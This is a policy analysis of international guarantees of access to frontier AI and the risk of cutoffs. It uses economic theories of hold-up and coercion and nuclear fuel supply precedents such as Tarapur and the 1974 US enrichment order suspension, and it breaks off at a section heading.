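# Guaranteed access to AI and the fear of being cut off

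## What an access guarantee promises and how it can be broken

An access guarantee is a promise that a state can keep using artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the chips and services behind them, as long as it meets stated conditions. In the simplest version, a state agrees not to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), or to build only up to some limit, and in return other states promise that it can keep using theirs. The state that relies on the promise is the recipient state. The company that supplies the model, cloud service, software or chips is the provider, and the government with legal authority over that company is the provider government. Either the provider or its government can end the supply, so a promise from one gives little protection unless the other joins it. Many states are already in the recipient's position without an agreement, because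 they never had a frontier industry to give up and buy services from American or Chinese companies.

The idea of offering access as an inducement comes from work on international AI agreements, where getting states to join is a persistent problem. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole states, not companies, against minimum safety standards. Certified states would bar imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. The same organization or a sister body would share safe AI technology widely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced models and open them to countries that accept conditions such as stricter regulation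 or limits on military AI. The paper calls this use of the Collaborative speculative. One precedent it cites is the nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply has failed.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, come closest to describing the bargain in its simplest form. A state that is behind may race anyway because the consequences of losing look so severe. If the leaders credibly commit to sharing the gains, that state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits. Drawing on formal models of AI competition, they add that sharing the technology itself can narrow the gap and tempt the trailing state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. What the leaders share therefore matters. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements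 on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found shared technology, joint research laboratories and trade privileges offered as inducements. An American version of the bargain was under discussion by June 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford held a workshop on AI sovereignty. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes it as "assured access" to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments.

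A cutoff is the ending or suspension of supply by the provider or its government. Trager and colleagues see the threat of one as useful because it gives states a reason to join and to keep complying. One option they describe is to require every certified state to write the trade restrictions into its own law, so that enforcement would happen by default and stopping it would take a collective effort. Under any guarantee, supply has to stop for a recipient that breaks the conditions but continue for one that keeps them. Cutting off a recipient that keeps the conditions is a wrongful cutoff, and most machinery that makes rightful cutoffs quick and certain will do the same for wrongful ones. Someone also has to judge whether a cutoff is wrongful. Trager and colleagues want states without frontier industries on the organization's board, partly to keep others from using it for political ends outside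 its mandate.

### Four forms of access

Most users today reach frontier AI through a company's servers. The model's weights stay in the company's data centres. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and chips. A user sends a request through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The company's computers then run the model to produce an answer or action, a process called inference, and return the result. The company checks the account on every request, so it can end access from the next request by changing a database entry, and the recipient has no copy of the model to run instead. The provider government can end access by ordering the company to do so, which is how the American developer Anthropic came to suspend two models worldwide in June 2026.

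A recipient that has a copy of the weights is much harder to cut off. It installs the file on its own machines, and if those machines do not need the provider's software to start up, the provider cannot shut the model off. The provider can withhold the next version and security fixes, or cancel the legal licence, but the old copy keeps working. Dennis and colleagues warn that some ways of sharing AI leave nobody able, in practice, to limit what people do with a widely spread capability or to recall it when a safety problem turns up. Weights are also the hardest form of access to obtain for this reason, since the provider cannot take the model back from a recipient that later breaks the conditions and must trust the recipient to protect it from theft.

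Chips let a recipient run whatever models it can get, including its own. The provider government controls them through export licences, which permit the supply of a controlled item to a foreign country or person. Refusing or revoking a licence stops the next shipment but leaves the installed chips running, so the loss builds up slowly, as machines fail and newer ones do not arrive. Turning to another country's suppliers may not help, because, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out, US rules also cover some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology. Access to rented chips, by contrast, can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". Dennis and colleagues list this among the advantages of cloud computing, but it is an advantage for the provider, and a state that rents its computing power is about as exposed as one that uses a model through an API.

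The last form is a share in a joint facility, such as a data centre or a model developer that several states own together. AMC Insights (2026) proposed such a partnership for "bridge powers", in which Sweden, for example, might contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models and some influence over how it trains and controls them. More parties can interfere with this form of access, and some can act faster than others. The host state controls the building and the power supply, and could close the site in a day if it were willing to break with its partners. The partners could outvote a member or stop paying, which would take longer. The government that licenses the chips would also keep its leverage unless the members can make their own. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organizations, is a national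 venture but has the same weakness. Brookings judges that its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors would remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

### Why access is mostly a flow

A stock is something the recipient keeps after a cutoff, while a flow has to keep arriving. A state can keep a model's weights as a stock, but it can't use them without chips. Every answer takes chips and electricity, so the state also needs a continuing supply of computing power, along with repairs and new versions.

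Trager and colleagues give some reason to think a stock could last, since using a model takes far less computing than building one, and many states could run an advanced model if they obtained it. But Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that using more computing to run a model improves its results in mathematics and general reasoning, so a recipient relying on a small reserve of chips would get worse answers as well as fewer of them. A stored model would also fall behind newer ones. In 2023, Ho and colleagues described models that had been at the frontier a year earlier as "both outdated and widely available". A model that is never updated may serve a tax office well for years, but it is a poor defence against an attacker with a current one.

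A recipient's fallback is whatever it can still use after a cutoff, such as a weaker domestic model, another supplier, or a store of chips. Brookings recommends that middle powers jointly buy and hold reserves of advanced chips, and maintain open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in case access to proprietary systems is restricted. It concedes that these measures would not close the gap with the frontier, but says they would make it harder for a single supplier or government to halt the most important uses.

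The harm from a cutoff is roughly how much worse the fallback is than the lost service, and nobody knows how large that gap will be. The Stanford programme's memo treats the size of the gap as a central uncertainty. If a few laboratories pull far ahead, a guarantee of access becomes very valuable, and so does the power to revoke it. If open models stay good enough for most purposes, states will want guaranteed frontier access only for a few demanding tasks.

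### Worse terms, rationing and cutoff

Even without cutting off access, the provider may raise its prices or attach new conditions once the recipient has built public services around the product. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate monthly use of an advanced model through an API (a million tokens, or word fragments, in each direction) cost about $18. That was very little in the United States, but about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token were falling fast at the time, though nothing obliged the companies to keep lowering them. New conditions may do more lasting damage than higher prices. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the provider's cloud. Either one weakens the recipient's fallback, which makes a later cutoff more harmful.

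Rationing is a separate fear because it requires no ill will. When chips are short, the provider has to decide who waits. Providers already cap usage routinely. In January 2025, for example, Google limited free users of one Gemini model's API to 50 requests a day. In a serious shortage, a provider or its government might well put domestic customers first, and a recipient abroad would struggle to tell a real shortage from a pretext. If the guarantee promised "access" without specifying a quantity or a place in the queue, this would not technically break it.

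A frontier state can also break the guarantee by cutting off access outright. In the coercive version that Dennis and colleagues describe, a recipient comes to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services, and the frontier state then threatens to revoke access unless the recipient adopts certain policies. They add that a state that had planned on the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised it anything.

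Some observers think this fear is overdone. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) interprets the June 2026 shutdown as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), using the only tool the administration had. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it could find less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. This argument about motive is persuasive, but it is less reassuring to a hospital or ministry that depends on the service, since the service stops whether or not the order was meant as coercion.

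### Guarantees and assurances

A binding guarantee creates an obligation that the recipient can invoke against whoever breaks it, while a political assurance is a statement of intent. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, it pressed the United States for binding security guarantees but got non-binding "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States in the Budapest Memorandum (Högklint, 2025, *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*). Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

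So far, Washington has offered at most an assurance on AI access. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's information technology ministry, on what US officials told his delegation in June 2026: "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off." The promise was spoken, the account of it comes from the Indian side, and Krishnan said only that he thought it amounted to an assurance. The wording would also allow the US to keep its promise without ever providing the next model, and Krishnan understood that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, ORF Middle East noted that foreign institutions had no means of compelling a private American company to let them use it.

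The European Union got less. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. His first request was for guarantees of future access to American chips and models, but according to Reiners he went home without even an informal one. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access after it lifted the June controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech* reports that American diplomats received talking points for answering the complaints.

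A binding guarantee would have to be far more specific than any of this. It would need to state which service is covered, whether later versions count, the quantity, the price, the grounds on which supply may stop, and which body decides whether those grounds exist. The provider's government would also have to sign it, since a company cannot promise to disobey a lawful order. Even then, a court can order a supplier to perform a contract within a country, but Dennis and colleagues point out that robust enforcement is often missing between states. A recipient with a signed treaty may therefore have no way to get the service back.

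## Why a sincere promise may still not be believed

If no court can restore a service after a cutoff, the recipient has to judge beforehand whether its suppliers will still want to keep their word in five or ten years. Their sincerity when they sign is weak evidence of that. By then, the recipient will have given up something it cannot easily get back, and the officials who made the promise may have left office.

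### Bargaining after the sacrifice

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment or sacrifice that is hard to reverse. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500 a day. The first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will do better by accepting. The paper's term for the $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi-rent". Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, later used the term "hold-up".

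The press owner can do the same to the publisher. Even a short stoppage badly hurts a newspaper, so the owner can invent breakdowns and ask for more money, or threaten to take the press away. That threat is credible even though it is illegal, because the damage would come long before a court ruled. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. A state that runs its hospitals on a foreign AI model is vulnerable in the same way as a newspaper, since even a short stoppage would do serious harm.

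Suppose a state's own AI programme is worth 6 a year to it and access to foreign frontier models would be worth 10. Leaving aside the cost of supply, switching creates 4 a year of new value. If the state and the provider split that equally while the programme still exists, the state gets 6 + 2 = 8. Once the state scraps the programme, its fallback is worth only 1. If the provider then reopens the terms, the value to be split is 10 − 1 = 9, and an equal split leaves the state with 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Even if the provider sincerely promises 8, a state that foresees this keeps its programme and its 6, so the extra 4 a year is never created.

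The same arithmetic gives two ways to rescue the deal. With a fallback worth *f*, the state ends up with 5 + *f*/2, so it will sign if it can keep a fallback worth more than 2. Or the provider could pay the state in advance, with a payment worth a little over 0.5 a year, and still keep nearly 4. The payment would have to be irrevocable, since the provider could renegotiate a promise of later discounts along with the rest of the deal.

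States have used each other's dependence on trade to extract new concessions. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American importers after Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Hawaii had to grant a naval base, which was unrelated to sugar, to keep its access to the American market.

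Detailed contracts have a poor record as protection where conditions change quickly. In 1919 General Motors wanted Fisher Body to invest in specialised machinery for closed car bodies, and promised to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This promise protected Fisher but left General Motors exposed, so the contract also limited the price to cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging more than the market average and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, and General Motors came to see the price formula as far too generous. Fisher also refused to build plants next to those of General Motors. By 1926 General Motors had bought the rest of the company. Klein and colleagues consider joint ownership likely wherever so much value depends on one partner. An AI contract would have to fix prices and quantities for a product that changes faster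 than car bodies did.

Enforcement is slow even when the contract is clear. Klein and colleagues mention Westinghouse, which cancelled contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts had not ruled, and customers who settled had accepted much less than their contracts entitled them to. Klein and colleagues also note an argument that the parties had anticipated this risk, which would make the case a poor example of bad faith. It still shows how little a legal remedy helps a customer who needs the fuel now.

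Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied the use of hostages to make promises credible. A hostage here is something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks its word. He observed that credible commitments and credible threats both tend to involve irreversible, specialised investments, but that commitments are reciprocal. In the AI bargain as described so far, only the recipient has done anything irreversible. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, uses a game in which one player decides whether to trust and the other decides whether to honour that trust. A large enough hostage makes betrayal unprofitable, so it becomes sensible to trust. The hostage may also compensate the victim or reveal something about the intentions of whoever posts it. A data centre on the recipient's soil could serve as such a hostage.

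### Control of a hub

So far this report has considered only a buyer and a seller, where the buyer is weak because it has poor alternatives. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces this idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in the 1940s that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if a trade relation ended. His argument does not explain why, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of its renewed penalties fell on foreign firms, some of which may have had no presence in America.

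Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain this by the shape of economic networks. Newcomers to a network tend to join the members who already have the most connections, because a payment system or a website is more useful when others use it too. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, and no single user gains much by leaving for a rival. Businesses built the hubs for efficiency, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. Governments with legal authority over the hubs later found that they could use them to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call the use of either power against other states "weaponized interdependence".

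A state with a network hub on its territory can use it against other countries only if domestic institutions can compel the hub to act. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies together could make SWIFT hand over information and exclude other countries' banks. Over the internet, American law let Washington demand data from companies but did not let it order them to cut another state out of the network. Two histories cannot settle a general theory, and Farrell and Newman present theirs as a test of plausibility. But the histories do count against the view that coercive power depends only on the size of a country's market or army, since the same country could exclude others from one network and not from the other.

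Farrell and Newman's later *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* describes denying access to such networks as a new form of sanction. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, 2021) extends the debate to monetary systems and to the weapons that interdependence gives revisionist states.

Frontier AI fits the theory imperfectly. A ministry gains little from other countries' use of the same model, and it can change providers without persuading anyone else to move, so the lock-in is weaker than with SWIFT. But there are few suppliers, and most of the leading ones are American. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, calls concentrated control of inputs to such a technology "a durable form of economic power". Every request also passes through the company's servers, which makes it possible to monitor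 them. And the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that Washington has the legal means to cut off access, which Farrell and Newman found it lacked for the internet.

Hold-up and weaponized interdependence predict different problems for a recipient. A provider that practises hold-up wants the customer to stay and keep paying, so the customer should face worse terms much more often than a cutoff. This may happen even with a friendly supplier, or after many suppliers competed for the original contract. Weaponized interdependence predicts that a government that sells nothing will order cutoffs for political ends, against states that may have made no sacrifice. It also predicts surveillance, which plays no part in hold-up. Joint ownership with the provider would be a good remedy for hold-up, but it would do little about a government that can give orders to the jointly owned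 company.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the government's leverage formally. A dominant state, the hegemon, threatens to withhold an input unless foreigners do something they would rather not do, such as paying more or making a political concession. They comply only if this leaves them no worse off than losing the input would. The hegemon can therefore extract at most the difference between how well off they are with the input and without it. In the example above, that difference is 10 − 6 = 4 while the state has its own programme and 10 − 1 = 9 afterwards, so scrapping the programme more than doubles the power others have over the state.

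In the model, other countries anticipate the pressure and act first, by subsidising home alternatives or restricting the hegemon's product. The simplest version concerns financial services, which become more productive as more countries share them. Each country's best choice is to cut itself off completely, but all of them end up worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor defences against it. This is the same problem as the refused deal in the numerical example, on a world scale. The separation is total because the model is deliberately stripped down, but the model also implies that the hegemon can gain by limiting its own power to coerce, because others then stay in its network. Neither hold-up theory nor Farrell and Newman's account reaches that conclusion. A provider government would thus have a selfish reason to make a guarantee it could not easily break.

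Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises steeply as control of an input approaches 100%. Controlling 95% gives much more power than controlling 85%, because the ten-point difference is enough supply to give a medium-sized economy a usable alternative. Their estimates cover finance and manufacturing, not AI, but if the same pattern holds for AI, a modest second supplier could remove much of the danger.

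A recipient might lose that second supplier without ever deciding to give it up. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a hegemon sometimes does better to press foreign firms one at a time than to press their government. Each firm weighs only its own cost of dropping a rival technology and ignores that its departure makes the technology less useful to the remaining firms. A domestic AI model that needs many users to cover its costs could lose them one by one in this way. Pressing the government, by contrast, lets the hegemon use its leverage over one industry to change the behaviour of another. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, traces such power to the ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships. On that view, a dispute over tariffs can endanger a recipient's access to AI even if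 the recipient has met every condition attached to that access.

### Revocable for violators, secure for everyone else

For a guarantee with safety conditions to work, violators must fear being cut off, and everyone else must be confident that they won't be. Researchers who study coercion have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in military settings. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will save it, because someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

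A country's strength makes its threats more believable but its assurances less so. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had respected an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had made further demands. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused and how likely it was to do so if Washington gave in.

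Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.34 and had no detectable effect on the threat. It also made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand. This is encouraging for a powerful provider government, because in this scenario a single kept promise more than offset the distrust that came with power. But the effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers, and members of the public reading a short story may respond differently from ministers deciding whether to close a national laboratory. Cebul and colleagues argue that officials would respond in the same direction, and they found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers.

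Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, studied the credibility of assurances in the nuclear negotiations with Iran, and his book also covers South Africa, Iraq and Libya. He used archives, recordings and interviews to trace what the threatened governments believed when they gave way or held out. In his reading, concessions followed increases in the credibility of assurances more closely than increases in the credibility of threats. South Africa faced pressure over both its nuclear programme and apartheid, and its leaders concluded that yielding on the programme would bring no relief while apartheid continued. Iraq destroyed its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully accounted for it. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or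 without them.

Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme by threats, 15 of which won some concession. That figure includes partial or temporary concessions, and he does not offer it as evidence for his theory. He also warns that broken assurances will be rarer in the record than the fear of them, because governments that expect betrayal do not make the deal. Finding few betrayed recipients would therefore be poor evidence that guarantees are safe.

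Even a sincere government can lose control over whether its promise is kept. A legislature may refuse to lift a penalty, an ally may impose one of its own, or an election may bring opponents of the bargain to power. American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur reactors stopped after Congress tightened the export law. Events elsewhere can have the same effect. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detained Americans. Iran released them, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Placing the money with a third party did not protect Iran's access to it, because Qatar yielded to the pressure.

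Pauly draws one remedy from his cases, which is to give each demand its own penalty so that a state that meets one demand escapes at least that penalty. The 2015 nuclear agreement did this by separating sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme from those over its missiles and foreign policy. An AI guarantee could similarly list the breaches that justify a cutoff and rule out cutoffs over any other dispute. But the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, so careful drafting evidently did not bind the next administration.

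### How much risk a recipient can accept

No assurance is perfect, and Pauly describes every concession as a bet that the punishment will not come. The more the recipient stands to lose, the lower the chance of punishment must be for the bet to be worth taking. Let access again be worth 10 a year and self-reliance 6. A year with a cutoff is now worth −20, because a sudden stop also disrupts the services the recipient has built around the system. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff in any year, relying on the provider is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. That exceeds 6 only while *p* is below 4/30, about 13%.

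A limit of 13% a year is more permissive than it sounds. At that rate, the chance of at least one cutoff in ten years is about three in four, yet reliance still breaks even because the gains from good years offset the losses from bad ones. But the calculation assumes that the state cares only about averages and can recover after a bad year, either by returning to the provider or by rebuilding a programme worth 6. If a cutoff instead leaves the state permanently with a fallback worth 1, and the state values each later year at nine-tenths of the year before, the loss from a cutoff grows by 45 in today's terms. The limit then falls to 4/75, or about 5%.

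A reserve does more to make reliance worthwhile than any plausible improvement in the promise. If stored chips and a usable model turn the result of a cutoff year from −20 into 0, reliance is worth 10(1 − *p*) and is the better choice at any risk below 40%. At a cutoff risk of 10% a year, the reserve saves 20 one year in ten, so it is worth paying up to 2 a year for it. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a similar choice, in which a country sets a supply target knowing that a rival may later threaten a trade crisis to extract concessions. It derives a target that prevents such coercion while restricting trade as little as possible, though it assumes that the defender has some political advantage from a norm against giving in.

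The same reserve would also protect a recipient that had broken the conditions, weakening the penalty that the agreement depends on. A reserve that lasted through a few months of arbitration would protect a wrongly accused state but still leave a real violator facing the full loss once it ran out. One that lasted many years would make the cutoff nearly useless as a sanction.

### What holds the provider back

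A recipient cannot look up *p*, so it has to estimate it from the supplying side's incentives. The supplying side benefits from a cutoff when its gain in security, bargaining power or domestic politics exceeds the combined value of the revenue it loses, the damage to its reputation and any hostage it forfeits.

Many people in business would say that revenue and reputation are enough to make a supplier keep its promises. The standard version of this argument, from Klein and colleagues, is that a supplier will keep its word if the present value of future profit from the relationship exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. They cite evidence that companies rely on informal understandings and very rarely on legal sanctions. AI companies sell to customers all over the world, who would notice if another customer were cut off without cause. The argument is strong, and probably right for most customers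 in most years.

The incentive to keep a promise weakens when the person deciding has a short horizon. In the hold-up example, the provider earns 4.5 a year from the recipient. If it values each later year at nine-tenths of the one before, an indefinite stream of such payments is worth 45, more than the one-time gain of 20 from a cutoff. An official who expects to leave in two years, and counts only those two, sees a loss of about 8.6 and takes the 20. In the extreme case, described by Klein and colleagues, both sides know when the relationship will end. Cheating is then profitable in the last period, so neither side trusts the other in the period before it, and by the same reasoning trust fails in every earlier period. Companies partly escape this because their owners can sell a good name, and so have reason to protect it to the end. An administration has nothing comparable to sell. Otto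 von Bismarck, whom Cebul and colleagues cite as a statesman who built a reputation for restraint, calmed Germany's neighbours for years, but his successors squandered that reputation. A government that expected AI to give it a lasting advantage over all rivals might reason as if the last period had already come, since it would no longer need anyone's trust.

The argument also fails in security emergencies. In Klein and colleagues' account, a supplier breaks its word when it gains more from doing so than its partner had allowed for. A profit margin that deters ordinary opportunism may matter little to a supplier that fears a cyberattack or a war. And in an emergency, it is hard for other customers to tell a wrongful cutoff from a justified safety measure, much as the publisher could not prove that the press had never broken down. If they cannot tell, they have no clear reason to punish the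 supplier.

The argument is weakest when one party bears most of the losses from a cutoff and another gets the benefit. When a government orders a cutoff, the company loses sales while the government gains any security or leverage that results. The company can truthfully tell its other customers that it had no choice, which may save its reputation but doesn't make them any safer from a cutoff. The government also loses tax revenue, industry complains, and allies start looking for other suppliers. The government may well care about these losses, but it will not weigh them as the company would.

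Leaders who make the promise in public risk losing more support at home if they break it. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, relies on this risk to make assurances believable. Cebul and colleagues doubt that the risk is large enough, and voters may be especially forgiving when the broken promise was to foreigners and the stated reason was national security. A hostage, too, makes the promise believable only if the government is unwilling to sacrifice it. If only the company would lose the hostage, a government that has already decided to sacrifice the company's revenue may be willing to sacrifice the hostage as well.

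## Nuclear suppliers that stopped deliveries

Nuclear fuel is the closest precedent for the AI bargain, since suppliers have spent decades asking other states to buy a service rather than build the plant that provides it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium from 0.7%, its natural level, to the 3–5% that most power reactors use. Weapons usually need 90% or more, and Yudin (2010) points out in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that the same equipment can reach either level. The other material used in bombs is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Suppliers therefore wanted customers to buy fuel without owning enrichment or reprocessing plants.

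In the early 1970s, only the United States sold uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale. Customers usually bought natural uranium from a country such as Canada and paid the United States to enrich it, so either government could interrupt the supply.

### Tarapur

In 1963 the United States and India signed a thirty-year agreement to fuel an American-built power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, summarised the terms in a parliamentary debate, Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). The United States would supply the enriched uranium, and India would use no other enriched uranium in the station until 1993. The fuel would be under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to detect any diversion to weapons. Because India had promised not to use a second supplier, it was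 exposed from the start to hold-up, in which a supplier uses a buyer's dependence to demand new terms.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful uses. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979) records India's position that a "peaceful" explosion was allowed. The Tarapur fuel was not involved, but other American material may have been. By the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that possibility, according to *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (Sarkar, 2019).

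Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. The Act allowed American nuclear exports to states not recognised as nuclear powers only if they accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear facilities, not just those using American material. India had always refused such safeguards. The House committee handling the bill named India and South Africa as the countries it would affect most, so Congress knew it was adding a condition halfway through a thirty-year contract.

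India argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty, because both governments had completed the necessary constitutional steps, and that a later domestic law could not apply to it retroactively. Successive Indian governments added that India's duties under the agreement depended on continued American supply. If the fuel stopped, India might consider itself free to reprocess the spent fuel already at Tarapur. In reply, American officials said little about the agreement. Each shipment needed an export licence, and the officials said they were bound by existing law.

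Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the new rule covered India's two pending applications, for 39,718 kg of fuel in all. The rule applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any earlier one for which the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. India had filed its applications in September 1978 and August 1979. The State Department held that they were exempt because India had filed in time and the first shipments had been reasonably planned for before March 1980. Bickwit (1980), general counsel of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed exports, argued in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* that Congress had wanted a fixed end date. He argued that if planned dates counted, an application for South Africa filed in 1975 could escape the rule even if the government took until 1985 to recommend it.

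Bickwit called the State Department's view "not defensible", though another of the commission's legal offices had just described the same question as extremely close in a case about fuel for Spain. His reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but it meant that the American government could bar an application filed on time by delaying its decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980) reported that Washington had resisted both requests while it negotiated for broader safeguards.

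On 16 May 1980 the commission declined to issue the licences, which sent the decision to President Carter, who authorised the exports on 19 June. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he endorsed the State Department's view of the dates and cited the need for good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He also warned that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its promise not to reprocess the spent fuel. That fuel served as a hostage of the kind described earlier, although nobody had provided it for that purpose.

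Congress could block the sale if both chambers voted against it. The House did so by 298 to 98, but the Senate resolution failed by 48 to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The American promise of fuel was meant to last until 1993, but the administration had told Congress that the stricter rule would apply to later shipments. By April 1981 India had received one of the two approved shipments, and an application from the previous September was still unanswered. American officials gave no hope of more shipments and suggested an "amicable termination". Narasimha Rao told the Lok Sabha that some earlier delays had almost amounted to default. From 1982 France supplied the fuel instead.

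Whether the cutoff was wrongful depends on whether India is judged by the original conditions or the later one. India had not broken the safeguards on the Tarapur fuel, and it had never agreed to the condition it failed to meet. Defenders of the American decision would answer that India's 1974 test had shown the original conditions to be too weak, and that no legislature could be expected to keep allowing the supply of nuclear material on those terms. Both points seem right, so a guarantee needs rules on how its conditions may change.

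### The closed order books

An American decision in the summer of 1974 to stop taking enrichment orders hurt far more customers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the country's three enrichment plants, had begun requiring customers to sign ten-year contracts eight years before the first delivery. It set a deadline of 30 June 1974 for reactors that would need their first fuel by mid-1982, and customers rushed to apply. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that the AEC had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and had requests for another 91,000. The AEC's plants could serve about 320,000 at most.

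The AEC suspended the signing of contracts on 9 June, except those President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran. On 6 August it announced firm contracts for all 15 waiting American requests, but for only 33 of the 78 foreign ones. For the other 45, it offered conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon, who left office three days later, assured these customers that the United States would supply them in any event.

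This rationing gave domestic customers only a slight advantage, since 14 of the 15 American requests would have qualified in strict order of application. The AEC redirected six firm contracts that would have gone to Japan, giving one to Puerto Rico and five to France, West Germany and Spain. The change of rule harmed American credibility out of proportion to the few contracts affected. American agreements with other governments promised "equitable access", which officials had explained to Congress and to those governments as first come, first served. They abandoned that interpretation when capacity ran short.

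Nobody lost fuel under a signed contract, and the shortage was smaller than the orders suggested. In a 1979 meeting transcribed in NRC's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), the Energy Department's uranium manager, Bill Voigt, agreed that customers could not really have used fuel as fast as they had ordered it. He explained that criteria approved by Congress barred the government from contracting beyond the capacity of its three plants, and that earlier administrations had wanted private companies to build the next ones. None did, and the government resumed contracting only in 1978. By then, most of the conditional contracts had ended. Neff and Jacoby found that holders had terminated 25 of the 27 signed contracts and converted the other two, both South Korean, into ordinary ones.

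### Canada's embargo

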